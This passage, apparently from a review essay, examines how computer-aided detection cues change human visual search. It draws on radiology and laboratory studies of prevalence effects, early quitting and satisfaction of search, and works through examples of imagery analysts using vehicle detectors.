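Cues don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible nodules. On the X-rays where the box was right, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. Their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points.

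Every radiologist read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may simply have been slower and more careful in the first session. The coverage figures also can't be compared with those for mammograms. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted each square that the gaze path crossed, with a margin of about 1.1 degrees. Typical coverage without boxes was 47% to 68%.

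Twelve of the X-rays contained a nodule and no box at all. The numbers are tiny, but they are the comparison that the mammography averages lack:

| Radiologist | Unmarked nodules found without boxes | Unmarked nodules found with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The second radiologist agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on 95% of the X-rays. On X-rays where the box was right, this radiologist's coverage was also higher with boxes (53%) than without (47%). Covering more of a well-marked image evidently doesn't prevent a reader from missing nodules on unmarked ones. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules in the session with boxes, which may reflect the extra time they took. The three differed too much for an average to describe any of them.

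### Watching a moving image

Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015) tested cues on moving images in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*. They recorded 15 virtual flights through the colon, each with one polyp (a growth that can turn into cancer), and made two versions of each flight, one with a CAD mark and one without. The 42 readers, 17 of them experienced with these scans, identified 74% of the polyps without marks and 87% with them.

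The typical reader's eyes started to follow the polyp only slightly sooner with a mark (0.48 seconds) than without one (0.58 seconds). That difference seems too small to explain the 13-point rise in correct identifications. Since readers of such flights rarely fail to look at a polyp, the marks probably mainly helped them recognise what they were already looking at.

Marks held the attention of inexperienced readers for longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) quotes the researchers' warning that CAD can be a major distractor for these readers. The researchers also ask whether a reader would miss an unmarked polyp while a marked one is also on screen. They couldn't test this because each flight in their videos had only one polyp. Steve Halligan, who led the work, told AuntMinnieEurope that a reader has only a short time to see a polyp before it leaves the screen.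 Analysts watching drone video face the same limit. A few tenths of a second spent on a false mark could therefore do more harm in video than on a still image, where the reader can go back.

### Stopping early or looking elsewhere

On a still image, the searcher decides when to stop. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) treat this decision as separate from judging whether each item is a target. In their model, the searcher checks items one after another while a signal to give up grows. When the signal reaches a limit, called the quitting threshold, the searcher answers that there is no target. Lowering the threshold makes searches shorter and misses more common. The threshold changes with experience and falls when targets are rare.

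In this model, cues could cause misses by lowering the threshold, so that people stop searching sooner. The best measure of that is how long people take to say "nothing here" on empty images, because finding a target can't cut those searches short. Cues could also draw attention to the marks without changing the threshold. People would then search for as long as before but have less time for the rest of the image.

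The mammography results fit redistribution better. Reading took about 30 seconds with or without AI. Subtracting the time spent on the cancer leaves about 25 seconds in both conditions, though this is only a rough calculation, because the reading times include mammograms of healthy women and the lesion times don't. Readers apparently spent those 25 seconds on a smaller area. The unchanged response times in the first experiment by Drew and his colleagues also fit redistribution. The slower pace of fixations that Taib and colleagues recorded doesn't help decide between the explanations, because it doesn't show when readers stopped.

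Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested directly for early stopping in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. Their 163 participants looked for a slightly offset T among rotated Ls. Each display had 12 letters on a noisy background meant to resemble breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T. One group searched without cues. For the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

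| Measure | No cues | Circle on 75% of targets | Circle on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, circle on the target | 63% | 89% | 84% |
| Hit rate, circle on another letter | 63% | 42% | 62% |
| Time to reject an empty display with a circle | 4.4 s | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to reject an empty display without a circle | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

The group without cues saw the same displays with no circles, and its 63% is for all targets. Miscues did no measurable harm when the circles were usually wrong, but when the circles were usually right, people missed many more of the miscued targets and gave up sooner on empty displays.

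By a rough calculation, stopping early could explain most of the loss. If people check letters one at a time, never check one twice, and recognise 89% of the targets they check, they have to check about 8.5 of the 12 letters to find 63% of targets without cues. That took them 4.4 seconds, so in 3.3 seconds they would check about 6.3. One of those is the circled L, which leaves 5.3 of the other 11 letters and a hit rate of 43%, close to the observed 42%.

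The match is closer than the assumptions justify. If people forget which letters they have checked and choose again at random, the same calculation gives 53%, and early stopping explains only about half of the loss. Real searchers fall somewhere between remembering every letter they have checked and remembering none.

Most of the speedup was also general. People with reliable circles stopped almost a second sooner even on empty displays that had no circle. Every display without a circle was empty, and some people may have noticed this. On average, that group estimated the chance of a target on such a display at 18%, well below the true overall rate of 33%. But this can't explain why they were another quarter of a second faster when a circle was present. Moher and colleagues conclude that people lower their threshold for the whole session and lower it again when they see a mark.

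This conflicts less than it seems to with the unchanged response times in the 2012 experiment. Some of the displays in that experiment had several marks, and the time spent checking each one could have hidden a tendency to give up sooner on the rest of the image.

Stopping early was partly sensible in the letter task. Based on the task's design, when a reliable circle surrounded an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was only 20%, down from 33% before the search. When an unreliable circle surrounded an L, the chance rose to 43%. Participants guessed fairly accurately, at 23% and 37%. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including those where the circle was on the T. People likewise search more thoroughly when told that a CAD system is less accurate, according to *The message matters*.

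The inference works only because each display had at most one target and the circle usually marked it. A satellite image of a port may contain any number of vehicles. After an analyst rejects a marked shed, the chance that an unmarked truck is parked at the far end of the quay may be no lower than before.

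## What changes when targets are very rare?

Targets were common in most of the experiments described so far, but an analyst watching a quiet airfield may go through hundreds of images without seeing one.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Participants almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

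The frequency of each kind of target also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players screen bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who sees trucks every day could therefore still overlook a rare type of launcher. (Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, since players had little practice with them.)

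### Stricter judgement or a shorter search

The model by Wolfe and Van Wert described earlier allows two explanations, a stricter criterion and a lower quitting threshold.

A stricter criterion makes sense when targets are rare. Take the analyst from the vehicle example, whose d' is 2.3. If half of the images contain a vehicle, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is midway between the two bell curves. The analyst then finds 87% of the vehicles and wrongly reports 13% of the empty images. At a prevalence of p, the best criterion moves up by

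ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d'

standard deviations. At 2% prevalence this is a shift of 1.7, after which the analyst finds only 29% of the vehicles and wrongly reports 0.2% of the empty images. This policy is best only if a miss costs no more than a false alarm. An analyst who considers a miss 49 times as costly should leave the criterion where it was.

Stopping early also lowers both figures, because someone who has searched only half of a picture has had fewer chances to find the truck or to mistake a shed for one. Yes-or-no answers alone therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

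*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments on why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People usually reject empty displays faster when targets are rare, which suggests they stop searching early. But they still missed rare targets more often when experimenters told them to slow down or made them wait before answering, so haste can't fully explain the misses. In one eye-tracking experiment, people who missed a target had mostly stopped searching before their eyes reached it. In another, people searching for rare targets stopped sooner and also failed to identify targets more often.

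Some experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used rapid serial presentation, in which the computer shows items one after another and the viewer can't end the search early. The paper attributes misses to failures of perception as well as to stopping too soon. Both causes seem to be real, and how much each contributes probably varies with the task.

Other misses happen when people press the wrong key, since someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row is likely to press it again. Kunar and colleagues let people change their answer to an image after moving on to the next one. When cancer was rare, this cut the miss rate from 18.5% to 10.2%, still far above the 0.7% at 50% prevalence.

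*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 between-participant standard deviations, and d' didn't reliably change. The calculated criterion may partly reflect early stopping, for the reason given above. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8.

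The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, people who get this feedback learn over and over that "no" was correct. Analysts seldom find out right away whether they were right about an image, so experiments with feedback may overstate how strict analysts become.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose mind wandering as a third cause. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls, and after one in four searches they said whether they had been thinking about the task. On displays with a T, people reported more mind wandering at 10% prevalence than at 50%, and they missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence did little to improve their predictions. But people rejected displays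 without a T more slowly when their minds wandered, whereas rarity makes these rejections faster, so mind wandering can't explain all the effects of rarity. Dewis and colleagues also think prevalence has some direct effect.

### Expert mammographers

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who believed it came from an ordinary patient. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session.

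The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half of the cases were cancers. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the bell-curve model, if a stricter criterion alone had caused the extra misses, false positives in the clinic would have fallen to about 10%. Early stopping may also have contributed, but 50 healthy cases, each read once in the clinic, are too few to tell.

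The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The six laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists in the clinic should have been more careful because their patients seemed real. The researchers couldn't have run a comparison in which only prevalence differed, because radiologists in the clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy mammograms.

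In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. They also warn against treating 30% as the hospital's usual miss rate, because they chose the cases for the study.

Evans and colleagues used cases with CAD overlays, so the effect can evidently occur even when cues are present. Because they didn't compare marked cancers with unmarked ones, it's unclear whether the cues made the effect larger or smaller.

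### What a cue means when targets are rare

A detector can work equally well at every prevalence and still produce cues that mean very different things. Its PPV is

PPV = (hit rate × p) ÷ (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The detector in the vehicle example marks 80% of targets and 10% of empty images. With at most one vehicle per image and no miscues, 10,000 images give these results:

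| Prevalence | Correct cues | False cues | PPV | Uncued targets | Chance that an unmarked image has a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 40 | 0.45% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% | 4 | 0.04% |

Prevalence changes the starting odds of a target, but a cue always multiplies those odds by 8 (80% ÷ 10%), and the absence of a cue always divides them by 4.5 (90% ÷ 20%).

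Suppose an analyst looks at 500 images a day. At 50% prevalence, 225 of them have a cue, and 200 of those cues are correct. The analyst also finds up to 50 vehicles a day that have no cue, and soon learns to search the images without cues.

At 2% prevalence, the analyst sees 57 cues a day, 8 of them correct, and has 2 unmarked vehicles to find. The analyst needs much longer than at higher prevalence to learn how often the detector misses a vehicle.

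At 0.2% prevalence, the detector still produces about 51 cues a day, but only about 4 cues in a five-day week are correct. There is a one-in-five chance that 100 cues in a row are all false. The detector also fails to mark about one vehicle a week, and the analyst learns nothing about the detector from that miss unless somebody finds the vehicle.

When only 0.2% of images contain a vehicle, an analyst correctly learns that nearly every cue is wrong and nearly every unmarked image is empty. But the detector still misses a fifth of the vehicles, just as it does when 50% of images contain one. An analyst who acts on either lesson will find fewer vehicles.

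### Cues on rare cancers

Kunar and colleagues tested how people respond to such cues in five experiments, each with 24 participants who had no medical training. The researchers pasted images of real tumours onto healthy mammograms. Participants looked for one particular cancer they had seen beforehand in the simplest version, and for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, in the harder version.

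The cue was a red box that appeared together with the mammogram. It surrounded 60% of the cancers, appeared elsewhere on the image for 20%, and was absent for the other 20%. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Each participant saw 100 cancers at each prevalence, which took 200 images at 50% prevalence and 5,000 images, spread over five sessions, at 2%. (The harder version added as many benign masses, so it had 400 images at high prevalence, and 4% of the images had a mass at low prevalence.)

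The rows labelled "no cues used" come from separate experiments with no boxes at all, and the misses are for cancers only.

| Measure | One known cancer, 50% | One known cancer, 2% | Eight masses, 50% | Eight masses, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, no cues used | 0.7% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Misses, box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Misses, box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
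| Misses, box absent | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| False alarms, no cues used | 0.6% | 0.2% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| False alarms, box present | 2.8% | 2.8% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| False alarms, box absent | 0.8% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 32.2% |

With one known cancer at 2% prevalence, only 60 of the 1,250 boxes were correct, a PPV of 5%. People still used the boxes and missed about half as many of the correctly boxed cancers as people who searched without cues. The instructions may have helped, since they said the box would most likely mark the cancer if there was one.

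People missed 26% of the cancers on images without a box, compared with 10% in the experiment without cues. Weighting the three kinds of cancer by their numbers gives an overall miss rate of 11.5%, so the boxes did not reduce misses overall. If people had reacted the same way, the detector would have had to box about 69% of the cancers to match the miss rate without cues. However, the two experiments used different people, and those who saw boxes had looked at five times as many low-prevalence images, which may have tired them.

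A missing box did more harm here than a misplaced one, probably because any box gave participants a reason to search the image. When they found nothing inside the box, the chance of a cancer elsewhere on the image was 1.7%, more than three times the 0.5% chance on an image with no box. Participants also took slightly longer to reject healthy images with a box (0.75 seconds) than those without one (0.67 seconds).

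With eight possible masses, misplaced boxes did more harm than missing ones. Kunar and colleagues conclude that both kinds of failure lead to more misses than searching without cues, but this doesn't hold for missing boxes at low prevalence, where people missed 16% of the cancers compared with 20% without cues. They missed fewer because they were much readier to report a mass. On healthy images without a box, they wrongly reported one 32% of the time, compared with 13% in the experiment without cues. They were also worse at telling cancers from healthy images, with a d' of about 1.4 on images without a box, compared with 2.0 without cues.

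The same is true of the total. The boxes cut misses of rare cancers from 20% to about 10%, but raised false alarms from 13% to about 36%. Overall d' fell from 2.0 to about 1.6, so the extra hits came from saying yes more often. (These values come from group averages, and the groups were different people.)

Misplaced boxes also affected how people classified the masses they found. With both prevalences combined, people correctly classified a cancer as cancerous 74% of the time on images without a box, but only 60% of the time when a box was somewhere other than on the cancer.

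The high false-alarm rate does not fit well with the idea that rarity makes people stricter. In a fifth experiment, 24 people did the harder version at 50% prevalence only, and their false-alarm rates were just 11% with a box and 7% without. People who had also searched thousands of images for rare masses were apparently less strict. Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. Without it, Caruso and colleagues explain, a long run of "no" answers may make people doubt that they know what a target looks like.

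### Why the participants weren't radiologists

Showing one person 100 cancers at 2% prevalence takes 5,000 mammograms. For 24 people, that is 120,000 readings, far more than radiologists have time for. The data are also hard to collect in clinics, because researchers can insert only a few test cases without disturbing patient care and mustn't interfere with how radiologists normally read. Evans and colleagues spent nine months collecting one clinical reading of each of their 50 cancers.

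Researchers get the larger numbers by giving up realism. Participants looking for the one known cancer answered in about a second, while the radiologists in the eye-tracking study took about 30 seconds per examination. Real cancers also vary far more than the eight pasted masses.

The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to experts, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. It is less certain that experts react to cues as novices do. Radiologists can use their knowledge of anatomy to dismiss a false box, which novices can't do. But long experience with the software may also make them trust the absence of a box more than novices do.

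### What experiments with frequent targets can get wrong

An experiment at 50% prevalence can show almost none of the harm that a missing detection box causes when targets are rare. With one known cancer, a missing box raised misses by 1 percentage point at 50% prevalence and by 16 points at 2%. But with eight masses, it raised misses by 5 points at high prevalence and not at all at low prevalence. Because prevalence had opposite effects in these two cases, no fixed correction can turn a result at 50% into an estimate for the field.

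When targets are frequent, most cues are also correct, so participants may act on cues more readily than an analyst whose cues are nearly all false. This exaggerates the benefit of cues. As with the mammogram test sets, participants see many of the detector's misses and may trust it less, which hides some of the harm cues cause.

Telling people the correct prevalence may not be enough to stop them from missing rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that, in searches for explosives, expectations from experience affect search differently than expectations from instructions. The wording of the cue also matters, and *The message matters* tested its effect with rare cancers.

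Recent experiments with cues still often use frequent targets, as the 2026 NHS study did. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* put a road hazard in every scene of one experiment and in half the scenes of the next, and the researchers acknowledge that prevalence effects tend to be larger when targets are rarer. The screening trial with about 106,000 women tested AI at real prevalence, but only for the programme as a whole.

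Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could routinely insert known cases as a quality check. An imagery unit could likewise insert images in which the detector had missed a vehicle, much as airports project fictional threats into X-rays of real bags. Half of the analysts could see each image with the detector's other cues and half without any, with targets kept as rare as they are in the analysts' normal work.

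## Does finding one target make people miss the next?

If a detector correctly marks several vehicles in an image but misses one, finding the marked vehicles could make the analyst overlook the unmarked one. Radiologists raised this concern about X-rays in the 1960s. W. J. Tuddenham suggested that readers who had found one abnormality felt satisfied with their explanation of the image and stopped looking, so the error became known as satisfaction of search.

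Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, produced the same error outside radiology in ten experiments with untrained people. It occurred when people thought a particular target was unlikely to appear and were under pressure to work efficiently. For example, a baggage screener who spots a water bottle might then miss a box cutter. Many researchers now call the error a subsequent-search miss, a name that doesn't assume a cause. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, these misses may account for up to a third of some kinds of radiological reading error.

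### Measuring the loss

As with unmarked targets, detection of a second target has to be compared with a baseline, in this case how often people find it when it is alone. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues introduced a method that radiology researchers still use. They took X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with an artificial lung nodule added. If readers detect the real abnormality less well in the copy, the nodule is responsible.

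Laboratory researchers often used a different comparison. They compared the hit rate for target A on images where people had found target B first with the hit rate for A alone. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this method can produce a lower hit rate for A even when finding B doesn't make people miss A.

Here is their example with a truck and a launcher in place of the two abstract targets. An analyst looks at 100 images that each contain both. The analyst finds 90% of trucks and 65% of launchers, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. On average, this gives 58.5 images where the analyst finds both and 31.5 where the analyst finds only the truck. If the truck comes first in 80% of the double finds, that makes 46.8 images. The usual measure is then

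46.8 ÷ (46.8 + 31.5) = 60%

The hit rate for launchers appears to drop from 65% to 60% only because the calculation leaves out images where the analyst found the launcher first. The launcher tends to be easy to find in those images.

The correct benchmark for this measure is the value it would have if the first find did no harm:

expected hit rate = (P × q) ÷ (P × q + 1 − P)

where P is the hit rate for the launcher alone and q is the share of double finds in which the truck came first. When Becker and colleagues applied this correction to two of their own experiments, the effect was no longer significant. It survived in another group's data, but the standardised effect size fell from about 1.6 to 0.95. Older laboratory estimates are therefore probably too high.

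Berbaum's method avoids this bias because it counts every image, whichever target the reader found first. But it can't distinguish the effect of finding the nodule from the effect of merely having a nodule in the image.

### Stopping early

The best evidence for Tuddenham's explanation comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people with no radiology training looked for semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had up to two faces, one fairly easy to see and one well hidden. People found 58% of the hidden faces when there was no other face, and 48% of the same faces when there was also an easy one. The loss remained after the correction for bias. People found 46% of the hidden faces after finding the easy one first, compared with an expected 55%.

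People also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. When they missed a hidden face that was alone in the scene, they searched for 16.5 seconds before moving on. When they found the easy face but missed the hidden one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, not counting the time spent reporting the first face.

A rough calculation suggests that this difference could explain nearly all of the loss. If people are equally likely to find a hidden face in each second of searching, someone who finds 58% of faces when searching for 16.5 seconds per scene would find 49% when searching for 12.8 seconds. If the chance of success drops as the search goes on, the shorter search would explain less of the loss. The search times also come only from scenes where people missed the hidden face, so they may not be typical.

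Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version of the task showed the same pattern. They found 69% of hidden faces when the hidden face was the only one in the scene, and 50% when there was also an easy one. They spent about 32 seconds on a scene when they missed a lone hidden face, and 21 seconds when they had found an easy one. Radiological training evidently didn't prevent this pattern in this task, though each radiologist saw only six scenes of each type.

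Stopping sooner was partly sensible because, in the first experiment, a third of the scenes with an easy face also had a hidden one, compared with half of the scenes without an easy face. The researchers didn't tell people these proportions, but they did say that no scene had more than two faces. Expectations affect how long people search in other tasks too. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

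Evidence from real X-rays supports this explanation less well. In an early study by Berbaum's group, radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities when a nodule was added, but spent just as long on the X-ray. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that the total viewing time includes time spent on the nodule, which could hide a shorter search of everything else. In a later study of chest CT scans, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the total hardly changed.

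That objection doesn't explain all the X-ray results. In another experiment, radiologists looked at the original abnormality for just as long whether or not a nodule had been added. In a further study, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so searching for longer might not have helped much.

### Looking for more of the same

Finding a target may also lead people to look for similar ones. A radiologist who finds a large fracture may then look for more large fractures and overlook a hairline crack.

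Biggs and colleagues tested the effect of similarity between targets in simulated baggage searches that used nearly 100 different targets. According to Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets when these had the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed the fewest when the two targets were identical, such as two pistols. Even then, finding the first target still made people more likely to miss the second, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

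### Keeping the first find in mind

A third possibility is that the first find uses up attention or working memory, leaving less for the next target. When Cain and Mitroff (2013) removed the first target from the display as soon as people found it, people missed fewer second targets. In a follow-up, the researchers ended the search at the first find and showed the same display again later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as one that had been alone from the start.

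These results fit the idea that people were holding the first target in memory, but removing that target also removes a conspicuous object they might keep looking back at. The second experiment also had people start a new search, which would help if they had been missing targets because they stopped searching early.

*Self-Induced Attentional Blink* examined searches for Ts among Ls and found that people were more likely to miss a second T if their eyes landed on it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Psychologists already knew of a similar lapse when people watch a rapid stream of items. This lapse could explain some misses when targets are close together, but not a launcher the analyst passes over ten seconds after finding a truck.

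Adamo and colleagues propose that the first target found becomes a template, a picture in working memory of what to look for next. The template would take up capacity and favour similar targets until it fades. The theory explains why both similarity and time matter, but it was largely untested when they proposed it.

### Becoming less willing to report

None of the three explanations fully accounts for a pattern in later radiology studies. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule made the radiologists less willing to report other abnormalities, but it didn't change how well they separated abnormal X-rays from normal ones. It also didn't reliably change how long they spent on the X-rays.

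This is the stricter criterion that appeared in the mammogram studies. A radiologist who has found a likely tumour may feel less need to mention a doubtful shadow elsewhere. In their early experiments, the researchers also found a real loss of accuracy, and they don't know why the effect later changed.

Readers may be searching less even when their results suggest a stricter criterion for reporting abnormalities. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, the CT study described above, readers missed more abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms when a nodule was added, while accuracy stayed the same. They also spent less time on slices with no abnormality, so a shorter search may explain both the extra misses and the drop in false alarms.

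### Does a cue count as a first find?

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) also tested whether software marks could prevent these misses. Sixteen readers interpreted 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Half of the X-rays showed some abnormality apart from any added nodule. A simulated detector marked every added nodule and nothing else. The researchers told readers to accept or reject the mark and then continue with any other abnormalities.

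Readers reported more nodules with marks than in an earlier experiment without them (49 compared with 43). But the added nodules still made them worse at detecting the other abnormalities, and the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.65. This loss did not differ significantly from that in the earlier experiment. Readers also seemed somewhat stricter about reporting abnormalities when they had marks, though that difference was borderline.

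So perfect marks on one kind of target didn't stop readers from missing other kinds. The experiment can't show whether the marks themselves did any harm, because every added nodule had a mark and no mark appeared without a nodule. Readers would also have found most of the nodules without marks. If a marked nodule has the same effect as one that readers find themselves, going from 43 finds to 49 would increase the loss by only about a seventh. The total loss was 0.03, so an experiment of this size had little chance of detecting that increase.

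A cue might cut a search short even if the person never accepts it as a target. In *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search*, Moher (2020) added a conspicuous but irrelevant object to some displays. When the object was present, people were faster to reject displays without a target and missed more targets in displays that had one. The same happened when targets were rare. *Delayed onsets are not necessary* (2023) found the effect whether or not the object appeared later than the other items. *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* found that asking people to concentrate on accuracy didn't remove the effect.

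These results seem to conflict with the letter searches described earlier, where red circles that were usually wrong did no measurable harm. The difference may be that those circles gave people a reason to search the other letters, while Moher's irrelevant object didn't. If this is right, a false cue is more worrying when the detector is usually correct, because the cue is conspicuous and also suggests that the rest of the image is empty.

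### Four marked aircraft and an unmarked launcher

Suppose a satellite image of an airfield shows four aircraft on the apron and a missile launcher beside a row of sheds. The detector marks all four aircraft but not the launcher. The analyst must report both kinds of target.

All of the explanations allow for a miss, but they differ on when it is likely and what would prevent it.

| Explanation | When the analyst misses the launcher | If the unmarked target were a fifth aircraft | What should help |
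|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The search ends before the analyst reaches the sheds | Just as likely to miss it, if equally hard to find | More time on the rest of the image |
| Looking for more of the same | The analyst is watching for aircraft shapes | Less likely to miss it | A separate search for launchers |
| Capacity taken up | The analyst looks at the launcher soon after confirming an aircraft | Still possible to miss it | Hiding each aircraft once reported |
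| Stricter criterion | The analyst sees the launcher but isn't sure enough to report it | Possible if the aircraft is hard to identify | Reporting doubtful objects too |

The similarity explanation makes the most specific prediction, which is that the analyst will miss the launcher because it looks nothing like the four aircraft they have just confirmed. The early-stopping explanation predicts a miss only if the analyst stops searching early. Evidence from radiology suggests that some analysts would look straight at the launcher and still not report it.

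An analyst would probably find the four aircraft without the software's marks, so the harm from finding them is different from the harm from marking them. The marks could even help the analyst find the launcher by saving time.

Say the analyst has 60 seconds for the image and would find the launcher 60% of the time if all 60 went on looking for it. Without marks, finding and checking the aircraft takes 30 seconds, which leaves 30 for the launcher. With marks, checking them takes 10 seconds, which leaves 50. If the chance of finding the launcher is the same in each second of searching, the results are:

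| Situation | Seconds spent looking for the launcher | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 30 | 37% |
| Marks, analyst uses all the time left | 50 | 53% |
| Marks, analyst stops early | 20 | 26% |

All of these figures are invented. The marks save 20 seconds, and the analyst does better with them as long as he or she spends at least 30 of the remaining 50 seconds searching for the launcher. An analyst who takes four correct marks as proof that the detector has covered the whole airfield may not search that long.

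Finding aircraft could also be a reason to search harder. In the forest scenes, a hidden face was less likely to be present when there was an easy one, but a launcher may be more likely near an airfield with four military aircraft than near an empty one. An analyst who knows this might keep looking, so the drop in detection could be smaller than in the laboratory.

If an analyst is told only to count aircraft, the launcher is what radiologists call an incidental finding, something important that they weren't looking for. *How did I miss that?* treats missing incidental findings as a separate problem from satisfaction of search, in which people miss targets they are trying to find. An analyst can miss an incidental launcher even if there are no aircraft in the image.

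No published experiment appears to have given analysts overhead images with several targets and cues on only some of them. The closest test described here, Berbaum's 2007 study, used chest X-rays with at most one mark each. It therefore can't show whether several correct marks do more harm than one, or whether analysts would use the time saved by the cues to search the rest of the image.

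## How well do people combine an alarm with their own judgement?

People who search with a detector tend to miss more of the targets it leaves unmarked, and a common explanation is that they rely too much on the software. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use the term "apparent over-reliance". "Apparent" is a sensible qualifier, because even a perfect reasoner would miss more of these targets with a detector than without one.

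### What a perfect reasoner would do

In the earlier vehicle example, the prevalence is 2%. Before the analyst looks at the image, the chance of a vehicle is 14% after an alarm (a cue on the image) and 0.45% after silence (no cue).

The analyst then looks, and what they see changes the odds again. Working alone, this analyst reports 75% of the vehicles and 5% of the empty images. Under the bell-curve model, that is the best policy for someone who considers a miss about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and who therefore reports a vehicle whenever the chance of one is above 6%. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general rule, which for an analyst who loses nothing by being right is

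evidence needed = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (chance of no target ÷ chance of a target)

An alarm or its absence changes the chance that a vehicle is present, and so changes how much evidence analysts need from their own look at the image before reporting one. This evidence is the factor by which the look must multiply the odds of a vehicle. Without a detector, the factor is about 3. After an alarm it is 0.4, so the analyst should report a vehicle unless the image looks fairly empty. If the detector gives no alarm, the factor is 14.

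The logarithm of this factor, divided by the analyst's d', gives the criterion. With a d' of 2.3, an alarm lowers the criterion by 0.9 standard deviations and silence raises it by 0.65. For the 1,000 images in the example, the results are:

| Images | Vehicles reported | Empty images reported |
|---|---|---|
| All, no detector | 15 of 20 (75%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| With an alarm | 15 of 16 (94%) | 22 of 98 (23%) |
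| Without an alarm | 2 of 4 (51%) | 10 of 882 (1%) |
| All, with detector | 17 of 20 (86%) | 32 of 980 (3%) |

The perfect reasoner finds only about half of the unmarked vehicles, compared with three-quarters when working alone. The invented analyst at the start had almost exactly the same hit rates, and the 25-point drop on unmarked vehicles looked like harm. If that analyst's false alarms also fell to about 32, the analyst was using the detector as well as anyone could.

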